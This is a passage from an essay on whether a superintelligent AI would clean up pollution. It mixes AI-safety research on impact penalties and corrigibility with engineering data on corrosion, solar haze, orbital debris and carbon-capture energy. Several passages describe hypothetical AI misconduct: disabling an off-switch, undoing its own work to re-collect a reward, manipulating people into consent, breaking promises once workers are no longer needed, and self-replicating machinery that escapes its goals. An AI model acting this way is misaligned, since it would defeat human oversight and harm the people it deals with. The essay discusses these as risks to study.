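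The AI's behavior would depend on what it compared the present with. If it used the world when it started, it would have a reason to stop changes it didn't cause. If it used a world in which it had never acted, it might undo its own work. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had never acted, so after collecting the reward, the robot puts the vase back on the belt. An AI like this might clean a river, collect its reward and pour the waste back in. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment.

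They count gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage an AI from disabling its off-switch, because doing so would make it better able to pursue nearly every goal.

The first tests used tiny grid worlds in which an agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, return the vase to the belt, or block a moving pallet that a person was waiting for. The full method avoided all five side effects. A version that penalised only losses of ability disabled the switch, and one that compared the present with what would have happened had the agent never acted put the vase back. Turner and colleagues reason that if abilities at different goals were unrelated, an agent would need an enormous number of random auxiliary goals before one of them happened to discourage side effects. Five random goals were enough, which supports their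 idea that these abilities are linked. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later got good results in larger simulated worlds with just one such goal.

Two recent papers build on this method. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks an AI's aims so that obeying people, staying possible to switch off and avoiding large impacts always outweigh the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from weaker overseers, such as smaller AI models, and raises λ after each bad outcome. In its tests, weak overseers restrained a stronger coding agent that had harmful aims. The paper's guarantee covers the average rate of bad outcomes over many decisions, which suits an agent that edits code all day but would offer little protection if a single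 bad outcome could be the loss of the oxygen.

### A cleanup is a very large effect

A planetary cleanup would change what nearly everyone could do. If a complete cleanup raised the AI's scores for fish, wheat and glass from 10 each to 19, 16 and 13, the penalty would be 18, the same as the penalty for using up the oxygen. This measure can therefore penalize repairing the planet as much as ruining it, while leaving the pollution alone carries no penalty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effect methods often use inaction as their baseline, which here means a world that is still polluted.

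People could lower λ, the weight on the penalty, until the cleanup was worth doing for the AI, but that would weaken the protection against other side effects. Raising the reward for the cleanup would do the same, because only the balance between reward and penalty matters. They could exempt the effects they wanted, but then they would have to list them, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Or they could measure the AI's actions against an unpolluted world, but then they would have to decide what places such as the Norfolk Broads would look like in that world.

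The measure may also work less well for a superintelligence than for a robot on a grid, because it tracks what the *AI* can still do. An AI that could put the oxygen back within a year would lose little of its own ability by using it up, so the penalty might be small even though people would suffocate in the meantime.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest working in small steps, which is more promising. In their model, if the AI keeps everything outside its current objective unchanged and people revise the objective at regular intervals, the world approaches the state people like best. They admit that it's hard to keep a large and unknown set of things unchanged. If the AI can't do that, people have to correct it before it does much damage, so it mustn't change the world faster than they can react. A careful cleanup might therefore be slow, even if the AI could work much faster.

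### Who gives the order

In the town with solvent in its groundwater, an obedient superintelligence could plan the whole cleanup and present the case to the council. But it would start pumping only if the council voted to pay, and contractors can already do the job for a fee.

Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, describes an imagined future in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (2026), a commentary for Project Syndicate. By 2035, people have spent $15 trillion on building a superintelligence, and they ask it how to live longer and more prosperous lives. It tells them to stop burning fossil fuels and to invest more than $6 trillion a year in climate action, as they have known they should since the early 2020s. It adds that the job is now harder because they waited, burned more fossil fuel to power its data centres, and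 took on huge debts to pay for those centres.

Friedman concludes that climate change is "a willpower problem" and that the technology industry mistakes it for an information problem. He would rather the United States introduced a carbon tax and modernised its electricity grid.

He imagines an AI that produces no new ideas, which makes his argument easier to win. He briefly considers new technology, but says even fusion couldn't solve the problem once the climate had passed certain tipping points. Fusion might not bring back an ice sheet, but it could still prevent further warming and supply power for removing carbon dioxide. His own two remedies also need willpower, as he half admits when he says American politics will make both difficult. If a lack of willpower would defeat the AI plan, it should defeat the carbon tax too, unless people become more willing to act.

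*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* points out that problems like climate change require many parties, who usually follow their own short-term interests, to act differently for everyone's benefit. A superintelligence would have to find a solution that was effective, affordable, quick enough and morally acceptable to all. Requiring everyone's moral approval is too strict, since governments often tax and ban things over people's objections. But someone has to overrule the objectors, and an AI that only follows orders can't do that on its own initiative. It would also follow the objectors' orders, so a mining company's AI would look for cheaper coal as diligently as a council's AI would look for a solvent to clean up pollution.

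People could order an AI to win the argument for them, and a superintelligence would probably be very persuasive. Russell's warning about machines that change people's preferences applies here too, because an AI told to obtain consent by any effective means might manipulate people into giving it.

### If cleaning up became cheap

The best reply to Friedman is that people's willingness to clean up pollution depends on the price. Voters who refuse to pay $2,000 each for a clean lake may not object to paying $20. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* concedes that an AI might find a fairly cheap and easy solution to climate change, but says there is a significant chance that it won't.

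A low enough price for carbon removal could even make an international agreement unnecessary. Suppose that removing a tonne of carbon dioxide would prevent $200 of damage worldwide, including $30 in one large country. If removal costs $300 a tonne, it isn't worth doing. At $100, the world would gain but the country would lose by paying alone, so countries need a treaty to share the cost. At $20, the country gains even if nobody else contributes. An obedient AI that cut the price from $100 to $20 would solve the political problem through engineering, much as Hassabis hopes.

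A cleanup will happen only if whoever pays for it gets enough of the benefit. Removing old mercury from a remote lake bed might be worth almost nothing to any one government, so it would have to cost almost nothing. Even if the pumps were free, the AI's time would be expensive if it could earn a fortune in medicine instead.

Low prices would also not settle which environment to restore, and they could make that dispute more dangerous. As long as a cleanup needs a treaty, countries that dislike the plan can refuse to sign. But if removing carbon dioxide cost $20 a tonne, one country could keep removing it until the climate suited its farmers, even if farmers in neighbouring countries wanted a different climate.

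## Which pollution damages machines

An AI that didn't care about nature and had no orders to clean up pollution would still clean it up if the pollution damaged something it used and a cleanup would use fewer resources than either the damage or local protection. How often that would happen depends on what pollution does to computers, solar panels and satellites. Engineers have measured much of this damage because companies already lose money when dirt gets into their machines.

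### Sulphur on a circuit board

Sulphur gases damage computers more directly than most pollutants. Sulphur dioxide comes mainly from burning coal and oil, and hydrogen sulphide from sewage, swamps and some factories. *Gaseous and Particulate Contamination Guidelines for Data Centers*, a white paper from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes two ways these gases destroy electronics. In damp air they turn exposed copper into copper sulphide, which spreads across the circuit board and causes a short circuit if it bridges two closely spaced tracks. They also corrode silver, even in dry air. Silver sulphide takes up more room than the silver it replaces, so it forces small components open and lets the gas reach the metal inside. Once all the silver in one spot has corroded, the circuit breaks.

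Either gas does little harm alone, but each becomes very corrosive when mixed with nitrogen dioxide or ozone, which are also in city air. Miniaturisation makes the problem worse because it takes less corrosion to bridge a narrower gap.

Engineers assess the risk by leaving strips of copper and silver in a data centre for 30 days and measuring the layer of corrosion. According to ASHRAE's *Controlling Data Centers' Air Pollution* (2020), equipment shouldn't fail early if the layer stays below 300 ångströms on copper and 200 on silver. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, so 300 of them are less than a two-thousandth of the width of a human hair.

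In laboratory tests for ASHRAE at 21 °C and 50% humidity, copper corroded significantly only when the air contained chlorine, and silver only when it contained hydrogen sulphide. At 80% humidity, copper corroded whichever gases were present. An AI could therefore protect much of its copper by drying the indoor air. Drying wouldn't protect the silver, for which ASHRAE recommends chemical filters.

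### Twenty-two data centres

Han, Coles and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory measured corrosion in ordinary data centres for *Corrosion coupons may not be useful for predicting data center equipment failure*. They placed metal strips in 20 American data centres and two in Bangalore for 30 days each between August and November 2010. Nine of the 22 cooled their computers with outside air.

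Most of the data centres averaged 125 to 200 ångströms on copper and 140 to 350 on silver, so some probably exceeded today's limit for silver. One had silver readings of 1,500 to 4,600, at least seven times the limit. Yet no operator, including that centre's, reported an unusual number of failures.

Han and colleagues doubted that the strips were reliable. Two readings from the same data centre had a 20–30% chance of differing by more than a factor of two. Silver readings varied more than fivefold even among strips that stayed sealed in their bags. The evidence on failures was also limited, because no operator supplied failure counts and the team followed the sites for only a few months. Owners may replace computers before corrosion breaks them.

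An IBM survey in ASHRAE's white paper, however, found that silver corroded by more than 100 ångströms a month in each of 31 data centres where corrosion had broken equipment. But most of the Berkeley sites also exceeded 100, without unusual failures. The IBM survey covered only data centres where equipment had broken, so it can't show how often equipment survives the same air.

ASHRAE and the Berkeley team agree that pollution poses little risk to most data centres. *Air Corrosivity in U.S. Outdoor-Air-Cooled Data Centers*, a fuller report on the Berkeley project that counts 19 American sites instead of 20, reaches the same conclusion about most centres that use outside air. Ordinary filters remove dust, and chemical filters or a sealed room deal with gases. Sealing a room means giving up outside-air cooling, which can reportedly save 20 to 30% of the electricity. An AI could keep that saving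 by building its next data centre somewhere with cleaner air, but this wouldn't reduce pollution for people in the city it avoided.

### Dirt on the panel and haze above it

A solar-powered AI would lose more to pollution. Micheli and Wilbert (2025) estimate in *Understanding, Measuring, and Mitigating Soiling Losses in PV Power Systems* that dirt on panels causes a loss of 4 to 7% of the world's solar energy. Operators usually wash the panels and do nothing about the source of the dirt. They try to wash a panel only when the extra electricity will be worth more than the washing costs, which is a smaller version of the decision the AI would face.

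Haze reduces solar output and can't be washed away. According to the University of Oxford's *Coal pollution is cutting solar power output, study finds* (2026), researchers mapped more than 140,000 solar installations and combined the map with air pollution data. They calculated that airborne particles reduced the world's solar output by 111 terawatt-hours, or 5.8%, in 2023. According to pv magazine, China lost 7.7% and the United States, where fewer panels are near coal plants, lost 3.1%.

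An AI could make up the loss by building about 6% more panels. If its industry doubled every year, it would add that many in a month. In China, coal plants cause about 29% of the loss, so filtering their smoke would recover only that share, or a little over 2% of the country's solar output.

Still, particles may be the best case of a shared interest between people and machines. They kill millions of people a year and reduce the output of solar panels by roughly a twentieth. The remedy is also simple. Rain and gravity remove most particles from the lower air within weeks, so cutting emissions is enough and no cleanup is needed. China's solar losses fell by an average of 1.4% a year between 2013 and 2023, probably because of stricter emission standards rather than less coal power. But an AI that ran on nuclear power, or collected sunlight in space, would lose almost nothing to haze.

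Smoke can do more damage for a few days. Xinhua's *Bushfire smoke can cut solar farm output by 70 pct* (2026) reports that, in a model of Australia's 2019–2020 fires, output fell by up to 70% within about 50 km of a fire and by up to 30% at distances over 150 km. The researchers behind the model also estimated losses of about 18% near Victoria's 2009 fires. An AI with panels in several regions could draw power from those outside the smoke until it cleared.

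### Debris in orbit

Dead satellites, rocket stages and fragments circle the Earth fast enough to destroy a working satellite. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) counts about ten new satellites and other payloads launched each day, and just over three intact objects coming down. When two objects collide, their fragments can hit others, and ESA now projects runaway growth in debris and collisions within a century. Its index of the long-term harm from current space activity worsened tenfold in one year.

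The CRASH Clock is an estimate of how soon a collision would happen if satellites stopped dodging. *Averting 'Gravity'* (2026) puts it at 164 days in 2018 and 5.5 days in 2025. *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025) suggests a danger line of 1.4 days, which corresponds to a 50% chance of at least one potential collision within 24 hours. By the same calculation, 5.5 days corresponds to a chance of about 17%.

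Satellites can protect themselves by dodging debris, much as other machines use filters. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) reports that Starlink satellites made more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in a year. SpaceX has already automated the system, and a superintelligence would presumably do it better. But dodging uses fuel and works only against tracked objects, and shields stop only small fragments. ESA concludes that the amount of debris will keep growing unless someone actively removes objects from orbit.

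An AI could reduce its exposure to orbital debris by sending data through cables instead of satellites, or by using low orbits, where the thin air drags debris down within a few years. Neither option would work if it wanted to build industry in space, because every launch from Earth passes through low orbit. It would then have a strong reason of its own to clean up the debris.

Clearing orbital debris would protect the satellites people use for weather forecasts and navigation, but it would hardly improve their health, since ESA rates the risk from falling debris as low compared with many everyday dangers. If there were several rival AIs, each might wait for another to pay for the cleanup. ESA says that only a globally supported solution can work, and this applies to AIs as much as to governments.

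### Water and heat

Chip factories rinse silicon wafers with highly purified water because drinking water would ruin the chips. They purify it partly by reverse osmosis, which forces water through a membrane that holds back dissolved salts. Even a factory beside a pristine river therefore needs a purification plant, and a cleaner river would save only part of the plant's running cost. ASHRAE also recommends reverse osmosis for the water in some data centre humidifiers.

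If every river near a large chip factory became unusable, the factory could use desalinated seawater instead. It might need 40 million litres a day, and desalination takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres. That would require about 6 megawatts, compared with the more than 100 megawatts a large chip factory can already use.

Heat is harder to escape, because filters can't remove it and air conditioners only move it outside. In a white paper, ASHRAE recommends air between 18 and 27 °C for computers, but many chips run at well over 50 °C, so 2 °C of warming would make them only slightly harder to cool. Solar panels typically lose about 0.4% of their output per degree, so the same warming would reduce their output by less than 1%. An AI could also build in colder places.

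The waste heat of a vastly larger industry would eventually threaten machines too. But people can't survive for long in fully humid air at 35 °C, while computers can be built to work in it. An AI that limited the heat only to protect its hardware could wait until much of the planet was deadly to people. It might also prefer to move into space.

### Poisons that do machines no harm

Many well-known pollutants damage living tissue but not metal or silicon. The table includes PFAS, a family of long-lasting fluorine compounds found in non-stick coatings and firefighting foam.

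| Pollutant | Harm to people | Harm to machines | Cheapest remedy for a machine | Incentive to clean up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur gases | lung disease | corroded copper and silver | filters, sealed rooms | weak |
| Fine particles | millions of deaths a year | about 6% of solar output | more panels | moderate if it uses solar |
| Orbital debris | very little | destroyed satellites | dodging, for now | strong if it needs orbit |
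| Dirty water | disease | ruined chips | purification at the intake | weak |
| Carbon dioxide | heatwaves, floods, lost crops | dearer cooling, more smoke | better sites | weak |
| Waste heat | deadly if industry grows enough | overheating at extremes | moving to space | strong only at extremes |
| Lead | brain damage, heart disease | almost none | none needed | none |
| PFAS | some cancers, raised cholesterol | almost none | none needed | none |
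| Microplastics | still uncertain | particles in water supplies | ordinary filters | very weak |
| Species loss | lost food, medicine and pleasure | little direct harm | samples and DNA records | weak |

The last column is a judgement, and some of its entries may be too low. Protecting machines locally gets more expensive as an AI acquires more of them, but cleaning the air they share does not. Suppose chemical filters cost 1 unit per data centre and cleaning a region's air costs 20. An AI with one data centre there would buy the filters, but one with thirty would save money by cleaning the air. The same applies to haze. An AI with fifty times as many solar panels as exist today would have to add nearly three times today's total to make up for the power lost to haze. Fitting filters to coal plants might cost it less, and would also give people nearby cleaner air.

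Growth in the number of machines could therefore turn a weak incentive to clean up into a strong one, provided that the AI's own factories weren't the main source of the pollution. If a pollutant doesn't harm machines at all, adding more of them wouldn't strengthen the incentive to remove it.

An AI indifferent to people may even add to lead and PFAS pollution. Electronics makers used to rely on lead in solder and coatings, and many switched to silver when a European directive restricted lead. Han and colleagues note that manufacturers blame this switch for a rise in corrosion failures, though with little quantitative evidence. Such an AI could go back to using lead. Chip makers use PFAS because they withstand heat and harsh chemicals, so an AI that needed more chips might well release more PFAS.

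The case for removing carbon dioxide is a little stronger than the direct effect of 2 °C of warming suggests. Extreme fires are becoming more frequent in several regions, and Micheli and Wilbert expect drought and dust storms to put more dirt on solar panels. Rising seas would flood ports and coastal power stations. A very large AI might lose more money from these effects than it would spend on removing carbon. But it would choose the temperature that suited its equipment, which might be too cold for farmers.

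Species loss is harder to judge because living things both help and hinder machines. Micheli and Wilbert list pollen, leaves, lichen, moss and bird droppings among the things that dirty solar panels. In August 2025 a swarm of jellyfish blocked the cooling intakes of the Gravelines nuclear plant in France and shut down four reactors. But plants also hold down soil that would otherwise become dust, although gravel would do that too. An AI might also want the genetic information in rare species, but it could store that in a freezer and a database without preserving the forest.

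### While the AI still needs workers

Until robots can do all the mining, building and repair, an AI will depend on people and will lose some of their work when pollution makes them ill. This gives it a reason to care even about pollutants that don't damage hardware. Similarly, in Mancur Olson's account, a ruler who expects to stay for decades has a reason to leave villagers able to work.

An AI that relies on human workers has more reason to clean up pollution if it harms them soon. Suppose haze makes 1,000 workers at a copper mine miss five days a year each, and each lost day costs the AI $200. The AI loses $1 million a year, so a $3 million scrubber for the nearby smelter would more than pay for itself only if the AI will need the miners for more than three years. Lead does some of its worst damage to small children, who won't start work for about fifteen years. An AI that expected robots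 to replace human workers within ten years would gain nothing by protecting those children, unless the lead would make their parents leave or work less.

If the AI relied on sealed housing and filtered air instead of cleaning up pollution, it would probably spend the most on people it couldn't easily replace, so chip engineers might get clean air while nearby pensioners did not.

Workers also have bargaining power in this period, because they can refuse to work. They could demand a clean river as part of their pay, even if the river had no effect on their output. The AI would then be cleaning up in exchange for labour, and the workers could insist that it remove lead or protect otters. They would need the cleanup finished, or a way to enforce the bargain, before the robots arrived, because an AI that no longer needed their labour could abandon a promise it had made only to get it.

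### Machines that remake the planet

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the AI safety researcher Remmelt Ellen argue that once machines can sustain themselves without people, they will make the Earth steadily less fit for life. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material that a machine or an organism is made of. Omohundro and Bostrom reason from what an AI would want, but Landry and Ellen rely on natural selection, so in their account even an AI that cared about rivers would end up destroying them.

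*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, breaks the argument into nine steps:

1. No system, however intelligent, can sense and predict everything its actions do.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades and copies itself will therefore have effects it didn't foresee.
3. Some of those effects will make some parts of the machinery grow more than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours those parts over parts that stick to the AI's original goals.
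5. Keeping the original goals in place against this pressure takes more control than any system can have.
6. The parts that best serve their own growth gradually replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI will eventually destroy life as a side effect, whatever its goals were at the start.

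In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen reports Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, adds that two agents' interests converge only as far as their metabolisms do. On Landry's view, sharing a planet matters less than needing the same things from it, so we can't assume an AI would want a healthy planet just because it shares one with people.

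The measurements on corrosion and haze partly support the seventh step. Moisture, sea salt and oxygen, all harmless or necessary to people, corrode metal. But machines and people both do better with less haze and less sulphur, and the temperatures ASHRAE recommends for data centres are also comfortable for people. Ellen points out that chip makers have to melt silicon at about 1,400 °C, but they do so inside furnaces, in towns where people live. The step would be stronger if it said that machines can tolerate a far wider range of conditions than people can, so their needs wouldn't keep the planet habitable for people.

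The fifth step is the weakest. The summary includes no proof of it, and Ellen agrees that the argument depends on it. A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* objects that small errors don't have to build up, since engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates and can add backups. Suppose three computers hold the same program and follow the majority. If each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption in a year, the chance that two fail in the same year is about three in a trillion.

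Ellen replies that such checks work for copying code but not for an AI that keeps learning and redesigning its own hardware. Such an AI would have to judge what each new design might do to the outside world, and any harmful design that passed the checks could spread. A defender of the argument cites Boeing, which had tightened its controls after two crashes and still had an aircraft lose a door panel in flight. This example shows that control sometimes fails, but not that failures must accumulate. After the accident, airlines inspected similar aircraft and found loose bolts on some.

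Another reply is that an AI, or a society of AIs, could hold a norm against polluting. Toddlers learn not to soil the house, and most Hindus in India don't eat cows although beef would feed them. Ellen answers that people and cows need much the same environment, and that nearly every machine would have to follow the norm, because a few that didn't could keep growing. But the majority could enforce the norm by inspecting one another and shutting down any factory that dumped its waste, as human regulators sometimes do.

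Selection pressure of this kind is plausible, and Pueyo's and Critch's companies grow under something similar, but nobody has shown that it must overcome a norm against polluting. Whether such a norm could hold it back for centuries would depend on how firmly the first AIs held the norm and how well they enforced it. Even a perfectly enforced norm would only prevent new damage, so the machines could obey it forever without cleaning up the lead that people had left behind.

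## How much energy and time a cleanup would take

Whether an AI would gain by cleaning up pollution depends partly on how much energy and time the work takes, and the earlier examples used made-up figures for this. Cleanups now take more than they need to because engineers use inefficient chemicals, since nobody knows better ones. A superintelligence could probably save most of that excess. The laws of physics require the rest, and no amount of intelligence would reduce it.

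### The least work that separation can take

Pollution is usually hard to remove because it has mixed with something else, and the laws of thermodynamics set a minimum on the work needed to separate it. In the open air, only about 420 molecules in every million are carbon dioxide, so one mole of it (6 × 10²³ molecules, or 44 grams) is spread through nearly 60 cubic metres. An imaginary piston that let nitrogen and oxygen through but stopped carbon dioxide could compress that mole until it filled about 25 litres on its own at normal pressure.

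If *x* is the fraction of the air that was carbon dioxide, the gas has shrunk to *x* times its first volume. All the way in, it pushes back with a pressure of *RT*/*V*, where *V* is its volume, *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *R* is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. Adding up the work over the whole stroke gives

*W* = *RT* ln(1/*x*).

At 300 kelvin (27 °C) this is 8.314 × 300 × ln(2,381), or 19.4 kilojoules per mole. A tonne contains about 22,700 moles, so it takes 0.44 gigajoules, roughly the energy in 13 litres of petrol. Taylor, Marston and colleagues (2025) reach the same figure in *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a report for the American Physical Society, by calculating how much disorder the mixing created.

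Returning the air to its pre-industrial state would mean removing roughly 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would take at least 4.4 × 10²⁰ joules. The world's energy supply passed 6 × 10²⁰ joules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), so this minimum is about nine months of supply. The last tonnes would need only slightly more energy than the first, because the minimum energy per tonne depends only on the logarithm of the concentration. *Climate technology primer (2/3)* calculates an average of 19.9 kilojoules per mole for going from 410 parts per million down to 278.

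According to the same primer, the oceans have absorbed a large share of past emissions and would release carbon dioxide as the level in the air fell, which might roughly double the task. Even so, the minimum energy needed would be less than the world uses in a year and a half.

### What real plants use

Real machines need far more than this. In one common design, a liquid absorbs carbon dioxide from the air, a second step turns the carbon into limestone pellets, and a kiln heats the pellets to about 900 °C to release the gas. Long-Innes and Struchtrup (2022), in *Thermodynamic loss analysis of a liquid-sorbent direct air carbon capture plant*, studied a Carbon Engineering design that would capture a million tonnes a year. It needs 273 megawatts, of which 252 are wasted. Estimates for plants of this kind range from about 6 to 14 gigajoules per tonne, according to *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide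 removal reviews*.

Much of the energy is wasted because a material that can catch a molecule as rare as carbon dioxide is in air tends to bind it tightly, and releasing it takes a lot of heat. In *Vacuum Moisture Swing Direct Air Capture*, Sinyangwe, Binney and colleagues (2026) modelled a process that needs no added heat, using a commercial resin that binds carbon dioxide when dry and releases it when wet. At a typical rate of output, the process would use about 2.5 gigajoules per tonne of carbon dioxide captured, but it would also lose 1.4 to 3.5 tonnes of water to the air.

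| Way of capturing carbon dioxide | Gigajoules per tonne | Years of world energy supply for 1,000 billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 0.44 | 0.7 |
| Minimum with compression for storage | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Modelled moisture process, before compression | 2.5 | 4 |
| Carbon Engineering's design | 8.6 | 14 |
| Range for liquid-based plants | 6–14 | 10–23 |

A perfect machine would therefore use about a twelfth as much energy as Carbon Engineering's design. That is fewer than four halvings, whereas computer chips have gone through dozens. Taylor and colleagues conclude that carbon removal can have no equivalent of Moore's law, the long run of doublings in what a chip can do. They also doubt that engineers will get very close to the minimum. Lithium-ion batteries return over 90% of the energy put into them, but they contain nothing as dilute as the carbon dioxide in air.

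The financial cost can fall because energy can get cheaper. Solar power costs have fallen by over 90% in 20 years, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How to Foster a Direct Air Capture Cost 'Miracle'* (2026). Taylor and colleagues estimate that the energy for a reasonably good capture plant costs $20 to $40 a tonne, while Climeworks, a Swiss company that sells carbon removal, has quoted prices of $500 to $600. Klaus Lackner, who helped to invent the technology, argued in *The thermodynamics of direct air capture of carbon dioxide* (2013) that the minimum energy required could cost as little as $1 to $2 a tonne if a plant ran on evaporating water or low-grade heat. Most of today's price is for equipment, materials and wasted energy, which better engineering could reduce.

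Jia and Kirk (2026), in *The inconvenient truth about direct air capture*, are much more pessimistic. They calculate that meeting even the low end of the mid-century carbon-removal targets with direct air capture would use more than half of the world's current electricity, and they would rather use clean power to prevent emissions. This is a strong objection to a human programme over the next few decades, but a weaker one to an AI whose power stations doubled every year or two, as long as they didn't burn coal.

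The energy needed to remove carbon dioxide depends heavily on the source of the power. Taylor and colleagues consider a plant that separates carbon dioxide using five times the minimum energy and then compresses it. With clean electricity, it uses 2.45 gigajoules per tonne removed. With electricity from an inefficient coal plant, it uses about 9.5 gigajoules per tonne, because most of the energy goes into capturing the carbon dioxide that the coal plant emits.

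### Moving the air and the water

A tonne of carbon dioxide is mixed into about 1.3 million cubic metres of air, enough to fill 500 Olympic swimming pools. Removing 1,000 billion tonnes would mean passing nearly a third of the atmosphere through machines, even if they caught all the carbon dioxide in that air. Taylor and colleagues estimate that capturing one billion tonnes a year, with air moving at 2 metres a second, would take an intake 20 metres high and 1,000 kilometres long. Removing all 1,000 billion tonnes in ten years would take a hundred of these intakes, enough to circle the equator two and a half times if laid end to end.

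Getting that much air moving at 2 metres a second takes less than 2% of the minimum energy for separation. Pushing it through a filter takes more. For every 100 pascals of pressure lost across the filter (a thousandth of normal air pressure), the fans use at least 0.13 gigajoules per tonne. The fans in the reactor described in *Parametric Optimization and Performance Analysis of an Internally Cooled Structured Reactor* need 0.90 gigajoules per tonne, twice the minimum for separation. Wider passages and slower air save energy but require a bigger plant.

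The gap between the minimum work of separating a pollutant and the work of moving the fluid that contains it is much larger in water. If a lake contains 10 nanograms of PFOA, a common PFAS, per litre, one gram is spread through 100,000 cubic metres of water. The formula for minimum work also applies to dilute solutions, and it gives about 170 joules for separating that gram, which a 10-watt bulb uses in 17 seconds. Lifting that much water 10 metres into a treatment plant takes 9.8 billion joules, which is more than 50 million times as much and about a year's electricity for a British household.

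The minimum work needed to separate a pollutant from water grows with the logarithm of dilution, while the volume of water grows in direct proportion. Diluting a pollutant tenfold adds less than 6 kilojoules per mole to the minimum work but means pumping ten times as much water. Even if a superintelligence designed a filter that never clogged and destroyed every PFAS molecule that touched it, it would still have to bring all the water into contact with the filter.

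A superintelligent AI could spread small devices through a polluted lake and rely on winds and currents to move the water past them. This would avoid pumping, but the speed of the cleanup would depend on how fast the lake mixed.

### What it costs to chase PFAS

Alison Ling, an engineer at the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, has estimated the cost of stopping PFAS from building up further. She considered only perfluoroalkyl acids, the best-studied group, and calculated the cost of removing them from the environment as fast as they are released. In *Estimated scale of costs to remove PFAS from the environment* (2024), she put it at $20 trillion to $7,000 trillion a year. In a presentation that June, Ling (2024) multiplied $0.9 million to $65 million per kilogram by 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year and got a lower range, $1 trillion to $600 trillion a year. World output is about $106 trillion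 a year.

With ranges this wide, no single figure is reliable, and they all use the prices of today's treatment methods. The volume of water to be treated is more certain, and no catalyst would reduce it. If 10,000 tonnes had already been diluted to 10 nanograms per litre, removing it would mean treating a million cubic kilometres of water every year, about 25 times what all the world's rivers carry to the sea.

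It makes the most sense to catch PFAS before it spreads. In factory wastewater at 10,000 nanograms per litre, a gram of PFAS is spread through only 100 cubic metres. The Forever Pollution Project's *The Cost Methodology* makes the general point that removing the chemicals costs less at the site of emission than after they have polluted a region, and that preventing their release costs even less.

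A later study led by Ling shows that cleaning up PFAS costs far less once emissions stop. If emissions in the European Union continued, cleanup would cost €52 billion to €200 billion a year, and, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry's *€200bn-a-year PFAS clean-up effort could only address less than 2% of emissions*, even the most aggressive effort would deal with less than 2% of what was being emitted. If emissions had stopped, dealing with the old pollution would cost €1.1 billion to €6 billion a year, according to NGI's *Less than two per cent of PFAS emissions can be removed*. An AI that kept releasing PFAS to make its own chips would add pollution faster than it could remove it.

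### Graphite pebbles and diamond trees

The boldest plans for cleaning the air rely on molecular manufacturing. In *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit propose covering the world's roads with solar cells. They say this would yield about 4 terawatts, enough to turn 10 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year into oxygen and graphite pebbles. They estimate that temporarily covering a tenth of America's farmland with solar cells would remove 300 billion tons in five years.

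The cleanup would take a lot of energy and time but would break no physical law. Splitting carbon dioxide into carbon and oxygen reverses burning fuel, so it takes at least 9 gigajoules per tonne, twenty times the minimum for separating the gas from air. Four terawatts would supply about 12.6 gigajoules for each tonne removed, so the machines could waste only about a quarter of their energy. The excess in the air is now more than three times the 300 billion tons that the chapter set out to remove, so the farmland plan would take about 17 years instead of five.

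Drexler later described a version that stores the carbon dioxide instead of splitting it. In *Knowledge Spreading* (2009), he wrote that 3 terawatts for ten years, from solar panels that would fit in a corner of Texas, could remove all the excess carbon. For today's excess of 1,000 billion tonnes, that would supply 0.95 gigajoules per tonne, and capture and compression need at least 0.7. Machines that used as much energy per tonne as Carbon Engineering's design would take about 90 years on the same power. If carbon dioxide released from the oceans doubled the amount to remove, even machines that used the minimum energy would take nearly fifteen years.

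Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology researcher, worked out a system in more detail in 2010. His abstract, given in the Foresight Institute's *New Freitas paper*, describes 143 billion "diamond trees", each weighing 20 kilograms, that would take carbon out of the air and store it as solid diamond. They would also remove other air pollutants. Together the trees would cover about 0.1% of the planet's surface and generate 28.6 terawatts of solar power. After some 30 years, they would leave what the Foresight Institute page calls "pristine air worldwide".

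This comes to about 18 trees for every person alive, each producing 200 watts and taking up less ground than a parking space. Over 30 years they would supply 27 gigajoules for each of the 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly three times the minimum needed to capture and split it. Freitas's plan therefore has far more spare energy than Drexler's to cover waste or carbon coming back out of the sea. The diamond would fill a cube more than four kilometres high.

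Freitas later estimated that equipment built by molecular manufacturing could capture carbon dioxide for about $21 a tonne. At that price, removing all the excess would cost $21 trillion, or a fifth of one year's world output. The blogger Peter, in *Diamond Trees for Carbon Sequestration* (2010), liked Freitas's 2010 report but thought it relied too heavily on a brief trend in solar prices. Those prices have since fallen so far that this assumption probably isn't the weakest part of the plan.

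The weakest part is that nobody can build the trees. Building them would require factories that place molecules one after another, quickly and with very few mistakes, and produce billions of tonnes of product. Researchers have moved single atoms on surfaces since 1989, but they have never made useful quantities of anything that way.

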